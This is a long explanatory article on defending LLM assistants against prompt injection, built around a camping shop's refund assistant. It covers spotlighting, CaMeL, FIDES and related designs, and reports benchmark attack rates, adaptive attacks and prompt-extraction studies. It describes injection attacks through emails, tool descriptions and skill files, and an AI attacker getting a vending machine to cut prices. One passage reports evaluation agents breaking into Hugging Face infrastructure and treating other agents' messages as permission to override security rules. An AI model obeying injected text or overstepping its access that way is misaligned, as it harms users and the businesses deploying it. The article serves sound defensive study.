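Ranking by source works only if the model can tell where each passage came from. In 2024, Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text more clearly without retraining the model. The simplest version puts delimiters around the text. Another replaces the spaces between words with an unusual character, so the mark runs through the whole passage. A third encodes the text in a format such as base64, which a capable model can decode. The system prompt explains the mark and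 tells the model not to obey marked text. In the team's own tests, spotlighting cut attack success rates from over 50% to under 2%. Markers were less effective in *INFUSE*. Delimiters alone are weak if the attacker can guess them and imitate the end of the passage.

StruQ, also from 2024, uses reserved tokens to deal with imitation. The application puts the developer's instruction in one marked section and outside text in another, and removes any copies of the markers from the outside text. Fine-tuning on examples with injected instructions in the second section then teaches the model to follow only the first. StruQ trains the model only to produce the right answer. SecAlign keeps the two sections and adds preference training, which also makes the attacker's preferred answer less likely. Meta SecAlign, an open-weight model family trained this way, includes the 8-billion-parameter version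 that did well on short inputs but failed on long documents.

Two other methods put the source into the numbers that represent each token. If e(t) is the usual embedding of token t, they change the model's first-layer input as follows:

Segment embeddings: h = e(t) + s(role)

ASIDE: h = R e(t) for data, and h = e(t) for instructions

Instructional segment embeddings, proposed by Wu and colleagues in 2024, add a vector s that the model learns for each role. ASIDE applies a fixed rotation R instead. Both methods give every word of the email a signal about its source, regardless of the email's length or style. In Zverev and colleagues' tests, ASIDE stopped only some of the attacks. A company that rents a model through an API usually can't add either method, because both require changes inside the model.

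### Results for recent models

The attacker model in *IH-Challenge* didn't learn during training, and Guo and colleagues suggested training both sides at once. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a system that does this. The attacker model, also called GPT-Red, earns a reward for a successful attack, such as an injection hidden in a web page or file. The defending models earn a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

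OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. In a copy of the arena from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, GPT-Red attacked the older GPT-5.1 successfully in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further progress with the same approach. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also gives the indirect rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Claude figure comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

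| Model | Type of injection and test | Attempts | Does the attacker adapt? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct, GPT-Red | Average per attempt | Yes | 0.05% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Direct, GPT-Red | Average per attempt | Yes | 0.01% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect, GPT-Red | Average per attempt | Yes | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect, GPT-Red | Average per attempt | Yes | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect, Gray Swan | Up to 15 | No, fixed attacks | 27.0% |
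| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect, Gray Swan | Up to 15 | No, fixed attacks | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect, Gray Swan | Up to 15 | No, fixed attacks | 2.0% |

The very low rates in OpenAI's own tests partly result from training against the same kind of attacker. Astra did worse than those rates suggest on Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks, which were collected from its public competitions. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, but the observed rate was 8.5%. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. The scores for Astra and Opus 5 may not be directly comparable either, since the two companies may have used different versions of the benchmark and different safeguards.

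Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were independent, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, using the standard 95% bound of 3/n. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that resistance to indirect injection improved again in those newer models. Anthropic announced their successors in November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

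Comparable figures for Google's models are older. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of up to 92% for a group of models that included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Google has since released Gemini 4, so these figures are weak evidence about its current models.

Attacks on Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%, so some scenarios are probably much harder to attack than others.

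Attack success also depends on the task. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attacks worked 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Extra safeguards lowered the 78.6% figure to 57.1%. A shop should therefore look for results from agents whose work is similar to its own assistant's.

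A model can also misjudge the authority of a message when nobody is attacking it. In 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure in search of information that might help with their tasks. According to Chen and colleagues, some of the agents treated messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

### Attackers who adapt

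A fixed set of attacks tests how well a model resists known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including Spotlighting, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, against attackers who knew the defence and could keep revising their attacks. They used automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, among other methods. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks beat most of the defences over 90% of the time.

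These attackers had more time and computing power than a typical customer. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5, so its success rates don't apply to them. But it gives good reason to doubt a low attack success rate from a test in which the attacker couldn't adapt to the defence.

Guo and colleagues did run adaptive tests on their retrained model, paying 127 people to attack it and offering bounties for success. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of assigned tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the retrained version, even though they made more attempts per task against the retrained one. The training therefore helped against determined human attackers as well as stored attacks. Adding a monitor, a second copy of the model that checked each reply for violations, lowered the retrained model's rate to 7.1%.

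The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model. The attacker's success rate started low but kept rising during training, and the monitor slowed the rise. The monitor had seemed to help the retrained model little on fixed tests, so such tests can underestimate a safeguard as well as overestimate one.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, a product much like the shop's assistant. It first tried attacks in a simulation, then used the successful ones on the real machine. It got the machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

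### Does more reasoning help?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them more chances to notice that an instruction came from the wrong source. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, using 12 open models with limits of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. When a model reached its limit, the software ended the reasoning and asked for an answer. If the model stopped early, the software added "Wait" to keep it going.

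With the longest reasoning limit, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of the injected instructions, up from 35% with the shortest. It protected a secret in its prompt in about 80% of extraction attempts, up from 60%. Earlier work by Zaremba and colleagues found a similar benefit against injection in OpenAI's reasoning models. Longer reasoning made little difference to how often models refused plainly harmful requests.

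The prompts in the injection test told the models not to follow instructions in the data. Wu and colleagues think the extra reasoning mainly helped the models recall and apply that rule. A model without such a rule might benefit less. The injected tasks were also fixed and mostly harmless, so the gains might be smaller against an attacker who adapts.

Longer reasoning can backfire if the attacker can read it. If each reasoning token has at least a probability p of revealing something it shouldn't, given the tokens before it, the chance of a leak in L tokens is at least:

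P(leak) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

At p = 0.0001, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The experiments showed the same trend. One 14-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek R1 kept secrets out of its reasoning roughly 60 percentage points less often at the longest limit. Its score on injections fell from about 90% to below 20%, but that drop is less worrying because the test counted any trace of the injected task in the reasoning as a failure, even if the final answer ignored it.

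Hiding the reasoning still leaves some risks. Some models call tools while they reason, so an injection can cause harm before there is a final answer to check. Attackers may also get a model to repeat its hidden reasoning, or may imitate the style of that reasoning, as in the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested. According to OpenAI, attacks of this kind worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and under 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. That is still far above Sol's 0.05% average for direct injections, so a model with a low average can still be much more vulnerable to one type of attack.

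### What a ranking can't settle

Even a perfect ranking wouldn't stop a false exemption in the customer note, because the note has the same system label as the refund limit. *IH-Challenge* instructs its monitor to follow the later of two instructions when they have the same authority. The customer note comes last in the shop's system prompt, so a model that followed this rule would let the false exemption override the limit.

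Contradictory system rules cause a different problem. If no reply can satisfy them all, C₁ is empty, and B₁ = B₀ under Guo and colleagues' formula. Taken literally, this means the whole system message has no effect and the user's instructions determine the reply. Real models usually follow one of the conflicting rules instead, but ranking instructions by source doesn't establish which rule matters more to the shop.

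An attack may also be compatible with every higher-ranked instruction. If no rule forbids sending customer notes to outside addresses, the formula would let the assistant comply with a stranger's email that asks for them. OpenAI treats tool results as untrusted and trains its models to resist this kind of request, so they should do better than the formula alone suggests.

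## Can an application keep untrusted text away from its instructions?

Training makes a model less likely to obey the fake notice in the camping shop's email, but some attacks will still work. Developers can also assume that untrusted text will sometimes fool the model, and design the application to limit the harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle behind this approach, which is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a consequential action.

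Such a design can stop the $400 refund even if the notice is completely convincing. It also makes an assistant slower and less capable. It usually depends on everything in the system prompt being trustworthy, which isn't true of the shop's prompt.

### Two models, only one with tools

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between them.

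Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1, and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1, so the controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then directs the controller to show $VAR2 to the user. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the only model that receives the email cannot delete anything.

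The summary is as untrusted as the email, because instructions in the email may have determined its contents. The application therefore never passes the summary to the privileged model either. Willison allows an exception for answers that software can check, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model defeats it. It also treats everything the user enters as trusted, including text an attacker has tricked them into pasting.

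### CaMeL: a plan before the email

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another gap. Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested in a meeting. Bob's address is in the meeting notes, so the quarantined model has to extract it. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the model may extract the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the wrong person without reading the malicious text.

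Google DeepMind's system, CaMeL, closes this gap as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, in a restricted version of Python. It doesn't see any emails or files.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program. When a step needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which must answer in a set format, such as an email address.
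3. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. An address extracted from an email inherits the email's tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. For example, the policy for sending email may require a trusted recipient. If the address fails the check, the interpreter can block the call or ask the user to approve it.

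The meeting notes can't add a step to the plan, because the plan exists before any model reads them. They can still change a value such as Bob's address, which is why CaMeL needs the tags and policies.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which presents a successor to CaMeL, points out that these policies consider only the current tool call and the origin of its inputs. A policy that allowed any refund up to $100 could therefore allow four refunds in a row for the same tent.

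### FIDES: the least trusted label wins

Microsoft's FIDES also attaches labels to data, but its model chooses one action at a time instead of writing a whole program in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every value an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted in the simplest version. A result carries the least trusted label among its inputs:

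label(result) = label(input₁) ⊔ label(input₂) ⊔ …

Combining a trusted label with an untrusted one gives an untrusted label, written trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted. If software calculates a refund from a trusted order record and an untrusted email, the amount is untrusted. Anything the model writes is also untrusted if any part of its context is, because the software can't determine which parts influenced the output.

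A separate confidentiality label lists who may read a value. Only people who may read every input may read the result:

readers(result) = readers(input₁) ∩ readers(input₂)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex's assistant reads an email from Priya with unpublished sales figures and another from Marco, who is curious about them. Only Alex and the sender are allowed to read each email, so only Alex is allowed to read text based on both. The assistant therefore can't send Marco a reply based on both emails without Alex's approval.

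FIDES checks these labels before each tool call. One policy allows a consequential action only if the call and its inputs are trusted. Another lets the agent send information only to people with permission to read it.

These rules would block too much in an ordinary agent. One untrusted email in the context would make everything the model wrote afterwards untrusted, so the shop's assistant could no longer issue refunds. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in variables, as in Willison's design, but leaves any trusted parts of a tool result visible to the model.

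FIDES can also label an answer by how much information it can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among k options at most log₂ k bits, while free text can carry new instructions. A developer might therefore let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence a refund but prevent untrusted free text from doing so.

### The shop's refund, step by step

Suppose the shop builds its assistant with a plan like CaMeL's and labels like those in FIDES. For now, assume the shop wrote the whole system prompt and that the customer's chat message only asks the assistant to check the email and handle the refund. The tent cost $400, and the fake notice is in the email.

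| Step | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The privileged model reads the shop's rules and the chat message | A plan to refund up to $100 if the item is faulty and send anything larger to a human | Trusted |
| The interpreter looks up the order | A tent, $400 | Trusted |
| The interpreter searches the inbox | The email with the fake notice, stored as a variable | Untrusted |
| The quarantined model describes the fault | "Torn", from a choice of "torn", "other" and "unclear" | Untrusted, three options |
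| The interpreter compares the price with $100 | The case goes to a human | Trusted |

The comparison in the last step blocks the unauthorised refund. The privileged model wrote that comparison into the plan before any model read the email, so the notice can't remove it. Even if the notice misleads the quarantined model, that model can return only one of three answers.

The privileged model might also write a worse plan that uses the quarantined model to determine how much the shop owes. The answer could then be $400, but it would carry the email's untrusted label. If the refund policy requires a trusted amount, the interpreter blocks the call to the refund tool.

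The customer could instead type the fake notice into the chat, where the privileged model would read it. CaMeL and FIDES both trust the user's message. That makes sense for a personal assistant, whose user has little reason to attack it, but not for a shop. An integrity label in FIDES can also list everyone who may have written a value, so the shop could accept refund amounts only from its own records. But a fooled model could still plan to refund the full $400 from the order record, which did come from the shop. The policy therefore has to enforce the $100 limit as well as check the amount's source.

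### Simpler designs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns for limiting the damage from an injection. Two are Willison's dual-model design and CaMeL's approach of writing a program first, and the other four are simpler.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Trigger an action on the list |
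| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, and the application combines the answers | Get their own document misclassified |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query |

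For customer service chatbots, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation patterns. Suppose a car buyer asks for a quote and adds an injection demanding a large discount. With context minimisation, the model turns the request into a database search, and the software then deletes the buyer's message, so the demand is no longer in the context when the model writes its reply from the search results. Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, this gives some protection against a malicious user.

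The camping shop could handle parcel enquiries with an action selector, but a complaint about a torn tent is harder to reduce to a fixed list of actions.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test that doesn't prescribe a design. Without human approval or another reliable check, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
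- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

Meta based the rule partly on Willison's "lethal trifecta", which covers leaks of private data. The last property in Meta's rule is broader, so the rule also covers actions such as refunds.

The shop's assistant has all three properties. It can't stop reading customers' messages or do much without access to their orders, so the most practical fix is to have a human approve refunds and outgoing emails. Meta warns that people may approve requests without looking, which is more likely if they get a lot of requests.

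An agent that needs all three properties can also start a new session, but the session must begin with a fresh context. A new chat at the shop doesn't meet this condition, because the customer note carries over text from an earlier chat.

### Security, lost tasks and cost

Researchers often test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Costa and colleagues ran its attacks on agents using GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on, after excluding three cases that AgentDojo scored as successes but they judged harmless or wrongly scored.

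The policies also blocked legitimate work. This table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Storing untrusted text in variables recovered some of the lost tasks, but FIDES still failed about half. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Today's models might do better, but they couldn't recover every lost task, because the policies deliberately block some of them, such as several banking tasks that ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

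Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a similar trade-off in *The LLMbda Calculus* when they reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with two newer models. Without policy checks, CaMeL completed 67% to 71% of the tasks, and 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded. With the checks on, it completed only 37.5% of the tasks, and no attack succeeded in 588 runs.

In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that wasn't in the plan, so few attacks succeeded even without the policies. For example, an agent asked to summarise recent payments has no reason to plan a new payment. Only the other 47 combinations test the labels and policies, so a near-perfect score on all 144 is weaker evidence that they work than it seems.

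Three papers that propose other defences measured what CaMeL costs to run: *CapLite* (2026), *ToolFence* (2026) and *AttriGuard* (2026).

| Source and measure | No defence | CaMeL | The paper's own defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CapLite*, tokens per task | 28,000 | 93,700 | 17,100 |
| *ToolFence*, seconds per task | 6.3 | 81.7 | 10.3 |
| *AttriGuard*, seconds per task on two models | 11.5 and 14.2 | 165.5 and 105.4 | About 32 to 41 |

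Researchers with a rival system have little reason to tune CaMeL for speed, so these figures may exaggerate its overhead. Still, they all show that the overhead is high, and a customer in a live chat might not wait a minute and a half for an answer. CapLite had less overhead and let through no attacks, compared with 20 of 13,935 for CaMeL. But the small models it was designed for completed only about 29% of their tasks with it when under attack.

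### When the next step depends on the email

A fixed plan works badly when the agent doesn't know what to do until it has read something untrusted. For example, the customer's email might explain that the tent was a gift and belongs to someone else's order. A human agent would then look up the other order, but an agent following a fixed plan can do so only if the model included that step before reading the email.

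Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, wrote 60 tasks that require this kind of replanning. The tasks also contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a request to log in before paying, so an agent can't ignore every instruction it finds. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. These are the results for GPT-4o and for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model trained to resist injections:

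| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT, which can revise its initial plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 55.0% | 9.0% |

Training preserved far more of the agent's usefulness here, but let more attacks through. The attacks followed a fixed template, so an attacker who adapted them would probably succeed more often against SecAlign.

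Li and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing replanning, which explains why the benchmark hadn't revealed the problem. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 as tasks where the right actions depend on the data. The counts probably differ because a plan can handle some of these tasks with a branch, such as creating a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting. CaMeL scored zero on tasks chosen because they need replanning, so that score doesn't predict how it would handle a shop's routine enquiries.

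Planning for more possibilities in advance helps somewhat. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents' plans averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo, and about half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. With the defence, the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models running without it.

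An application can also let a little untrusted information reach the model that has the tools. In *Twin Agent* (2026), that model receives only short hints, which a detector first checks for injections. The hints let the agent adapt its plan, but its security again depends on a model recognising or resisting an attack.

Open-ended requests suit a fixed plan least, and they are often the ones that most need protection. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that, without a defence, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash in banking tasks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and 13.9% when the user fully specified the request.

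### False answers that break no rule

Isolation can't ensure that the quarantined model's answers are true. Suppose a customer wants a refund on an undamaged $80 stove and sends an email that gets the quarantined model to report a fault. If the shop allows small refunds based on that answer, the software refunds the $80 without breaking any policy. The shop can limit the loss, but preventing it would require better evidence that the stove is faulty.

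Garby and colleagues found a similar case with Randori, an agent they built on an interpreter they had proved correct. Two of 1,296 attack runs succeeded, both on the same task. In that task, the user asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can show that the file's instructions are untrusted, but not whether the payment is the one the user wanted.

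Foerster and colleagues call a related attack "branch steering". Their agent's plans often include a step for dismissing a cookie popup. If an attacker puts a fake popup in an advertisement, the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's website. The click is part of the plan, so checking that the agent follows the plan doesn't stop the attack.

Software errors can also make the labels wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer string. In the shop's assistant, a similar error could cause part of the fake notice to be treated as trusted. Proving the interpreter correct rules out such errors, but the shop could still mislabel a source.

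### Who writes the policies?

These ideas have begun to reach products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also worked with GitHub to add experimental support for FIDES to the coding agent Copilot CLI.

GitHub's connector can now label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. Under a suitable policy, an agent that has read both a stranger's issue and private code can't post publicly on its own. This would block the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated in 2025.

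Connecting other tools takes more work. Microsoft's experimental gateway needs three things for each tool: a description of its output format, a function that carries labels from inputs to results, and a policy. For its six tools, the shop would have to write or choose 18 pieces and then maintain them. Forgetting one can be dangerous because Agent Framework treats output from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If the shop forgot to label its inbox search, the framework would treat the fake notice as trusted text.

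CaMeL's developers acknowledge that security policies are a burden to write and maintain, and that people who get too many approval requests may start agreeing to everything. Willison is nervous about any system that makes end users think about security policies, which he finds difficult even after two decades of working on application security. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, also raises the question of whether users can write good policies.

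The camping shop is in a better position than most individual users because it has only six tools and its staff know the refund rules. Permissions are harder to set for large agents. With Progent, a defence that updates an agent's tool permissions as it works, a GPT-4o agent completed 6.7% of *AgentDyn*'s tasks, compared with 53.3% without a defence. Li and colleagues found that Progent had difficulty assigning the right permissions when there were many tools.

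### When outsiders write part of the system prompt

FIDES assumes that system messages and tool descriptions are trusted, and *Twin Agent* assumes the same about system messages. But in the camping shop's system prompt, the courier wrote one of the tool descriptions, and the customer note contains whatever the customer got the assistant to save. The privileged model reads both before it plans. If the courier's description included a false rule that every parcel enquiry requires sending the customer's address to an outside server, the model could add that step to the plan, and the software would then label the step as trusted.

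Labelling the courier's description as untrusted would make the policies block every refund. In FIDES, the model's output takes the least trusted label among everything it reads, including the tool descriptions, so the context would be untrusted before the customer typed anything. Unless the shop kept outsiders' text away from the privileged model, it would have to either falsely label the description as trusted or accept an assistant that can't issue refunds.

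The customer note is fairly easy to keep away from the instructions, because the application can store it as a variable and treat it like an email. The tool description is harder, because the model can't plan to use the parcel tracker without a description of what it does. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) proposes Tool-Guard, which relies on isolated planning to defend against poisoned descriptions. On AgentDojo, Tool-Guard used about 1.4 times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

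CaMeL can also make tool descriptions longer. An ordinary agent can call a tool and then look at the output, but CaMeL has to write the code that handles the output before seeing it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that reasonable performance required adding the full output format to every tool description. If outside companies write those additions, the privileged model reads more of their text.

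The protection is therefore only as reliable as the people who write the privileged model's prompt, and each outside author adds to the risk.

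## What should be moved out of the system prompt?

A shop can depend less on its system prompt by removing secrets such as passwords, which should never have been there, and by enforcing rules such as the refund limit in software. Those rules can then stay in the prompt as guidance. OWASP advises developers to keep sensitive data in systems that the model can't access directly, and to put critical controls in software that behaves predictably and leaves a record for auditors.

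### The shop's prompt, before and after

Suppose the camping shop's assistant now has 26 tools, 20 of which it rarely uses, such as one for ordering spare tent poles. The shop has added a long repair procedure to the system prompt, and a developer has pasted in the password for the courier's tracking service. The token counts below are illustrative, and the one for tools assumes 950 tokens per description, about the average for the 58 tools in an example from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*.

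| Item | Tokens before | Tokens after | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role, tone and task guidance | 600 | 600 | System prompt |
| Refund limit | 40 | 40 | System prompt, and code that checks every refund |
| Eleven other policy rules | 460 | 460 | System prompt |
| Courier password | 20 | 0 | Storage on the shop's server |
| Customer note | 280 | 0 | Customer database |
| Repair procedure | 2,000 | 60 | A skill that the assistant opens when needed |
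| Six everyday tools | 5,700 | 5,700 | System prompt |
| Twenty rarely used tools | 19,000 | 500 | A searchable list |
| Total | 28,100 | 7,360 | |

The prompt shrinks by 74%, almost entirely from moving the rarely used tools out. Removing the password and the customer note saves only 300 tokens, and enforcing the refund limit in code saves none, but those changes probably improve security the most.

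### Passwords, customer data and refunds

To track a parcel, the model needs to supply the parcel's number but not the courier's password. The shop's server can add the password when it contacts the courier. The password then can't leak through the model or the company that hosts it, because neither receives it.

Some developers put credentials in their prompts. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, sent extraction requests to 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms and concluded that 1,064 leaked their system prompts. About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions to keep the prompt secret. Seventeen of the 1,064 (about 1.6%) exposed access secrets such as API keys. One of these, a popular travel planner, had a mapping service's key in its prompt, which strangers could have used at the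 developer's expense.

When a developer couldn't confirm a leak, the researchers looked for consistent content in at least 7 of 10 attempts. A model can invent the same prompt more than once, so the total may include some false positives.

The assistant should have access only to customer data that the logged-in customer is allowed to see. When the model looks up an order, the shop's server should check that the order belongs to that customer, regardless of which customer the model names. An injection then can't fetch another customer's address. It could still send out the current customer's data, because the assistant needs access to it.

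The customer note can go in the same database. The assistant would then receive it as a tool result rather than as part of the system prompt, so a false exemption from the refund limit would have less authority.

OWASP also recommends using several agents when tasks need different levels of access. For example, one of the shop's agents could read incoming email and another could send replies. This would help only if the second agent never received instructions from the incoming messages.

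The refund function should check the total refunded on each order, not just the amount of each refund. If the order cost P and the shop has already refunded R, the function should approve a new refund r only when:

R + r ≤ min($100, P)

Anything else goes to a human. The function must take P and R from the shop's records, since a fooled model could supply false values. The refund rule should also stay in the prompt, because without it the assistant might promise a customer a $400 refund that the function then rejects.

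### Loading tools and skills on demand

Anthropic's tool search, introduced in November 2025, lets an application keep most of its tool descriptions out of the context until the model needs them. The application sends all the descriptions to Anthropic but marks some as deferred. At first, the model receives only the search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and any tools the developer chose to keep loaded. When the model needs another tool, it writes a search query. The software compares the query with the names and descriptions of the deferred tools, then adds the full descriptions of the matches, typically three to five, to the context.

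In one example with more than 50 tools, this cut the context at the start of a task from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Anthropic calls this an 85% reduction, although those figures work out to 89%. In its internal tests with large sets of tools, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. A shorter list makes the model less likely to confuse tools with similar names. The newer model gained less, so today's models may gain even less.

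The extra search also takes time. Anthropic expects it to bring little benefit to applications with fewer than ten tools, so the camping shop didn't need it with only six. With 26 tools, a search that returned three descriptions would add about 2,850 tokens, but only to conversations that needed them.

Skills already load in stages, so the shop's repair procedure would take up only about 60 tokens until a customer asked for a repair.

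### The text still arrives

On-demand loading can reduce the number of outside authors whose text enters a conversation. Suppose ten companies wrote the shop's rarely used tool descriptions, and each has an independent 1% chance of being malicious or compromised. The chance that at least one bad author's text is loaded is 9.6% with all ten companies' descriptions, but 2% with only two companies' descriptions. A malicious description could not affect conversations that never load it, but it would still reach any conversation whose search returned it.

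A malicious tool description might be more effective when loaded on demand than in the system prompt, because it would arrive while the model is choosing its next step. Tool results also arrive at that point, and their timing may have helped the attacks in *MCP-ITP*. By then, the context may also contain a stranger's email, which could include an instruction to search for a tool that the customer's request doesn't require.

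If outsiders can add tools to the collection, they may also be able to manipulate the search. *ToolFlood* (2026) describes an attack that fills all the top search results with the attacker's tools, so the legitimate ones never reach the model. Checking the model's choice of tool doesn't help, because every option is the attacker's. The camping shop can avoid this by searching only tools it has approved, while an agent that searches a public marketplace is more exposed.

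Skill files can be an effective way to attack an agent. According to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), malicious skill files succeeded 69.4% of the time on average in ClawSafety, a benchmark of personal agents, more often than any other type of injection tested.

Some skills also change after a developer has reviewed them. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* describes a skill that tells the agent to download new copies of its instruction files from a website, so whoever controls the website can change the agent's instructions. The same study found passwords or other secrets written into 34 skills on ClawHub, so moving a secret from the prompt into a skill doesn't secure it.

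The shop should therefore load its own fixed copies of skills and tool descriptions, and review them as carefully as the text that is always in the prompt.

### Output filters and marker strings

After these changes, the shop may still want to keep its remaining rules private. It could use an output filter, which checks each reply before the customer receives it. One common filter blocks any reply that shares five consecutive words with the system prompt, so a translation or a thorough paraphrase of the refund rule can get past it. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) concluded that such filters were insufficient.

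*ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2026) tested a five-word filter on 264 pairs of a model and a system prompt, using 193 extraction requests. The filter protected only 42.8% of the pairs. It did worse with larger models, which were better at following requests to disguise the leaked text.

The filter also blocked useful answers. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell to 5% of its usual level, probably because its answers shared phrases with the worked examples in its prompt. The shop's assistant could have the same problem whenever it explained a policy in the shop's own words.

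A marker string avoids most of these false alarms because it is a random code that should not appear in an ordinary reply. The developer puts the code in the system prompt, and software that finds it in a reply can block the reply and alert the developer. If the code turns up on a website, the developer knows that the prompt has leaked.

The code in the Nevan project was much like a marker string. A filter that searched for it would have blocked all 300 leaks that Serpa and colleagues recorded, including the French translations. But their attacker was trying to get the code. An attacker who wants the shop's refund rule could ask for only that line, which wouldn't contain the marker, or for the whole prompt in an encoded form.

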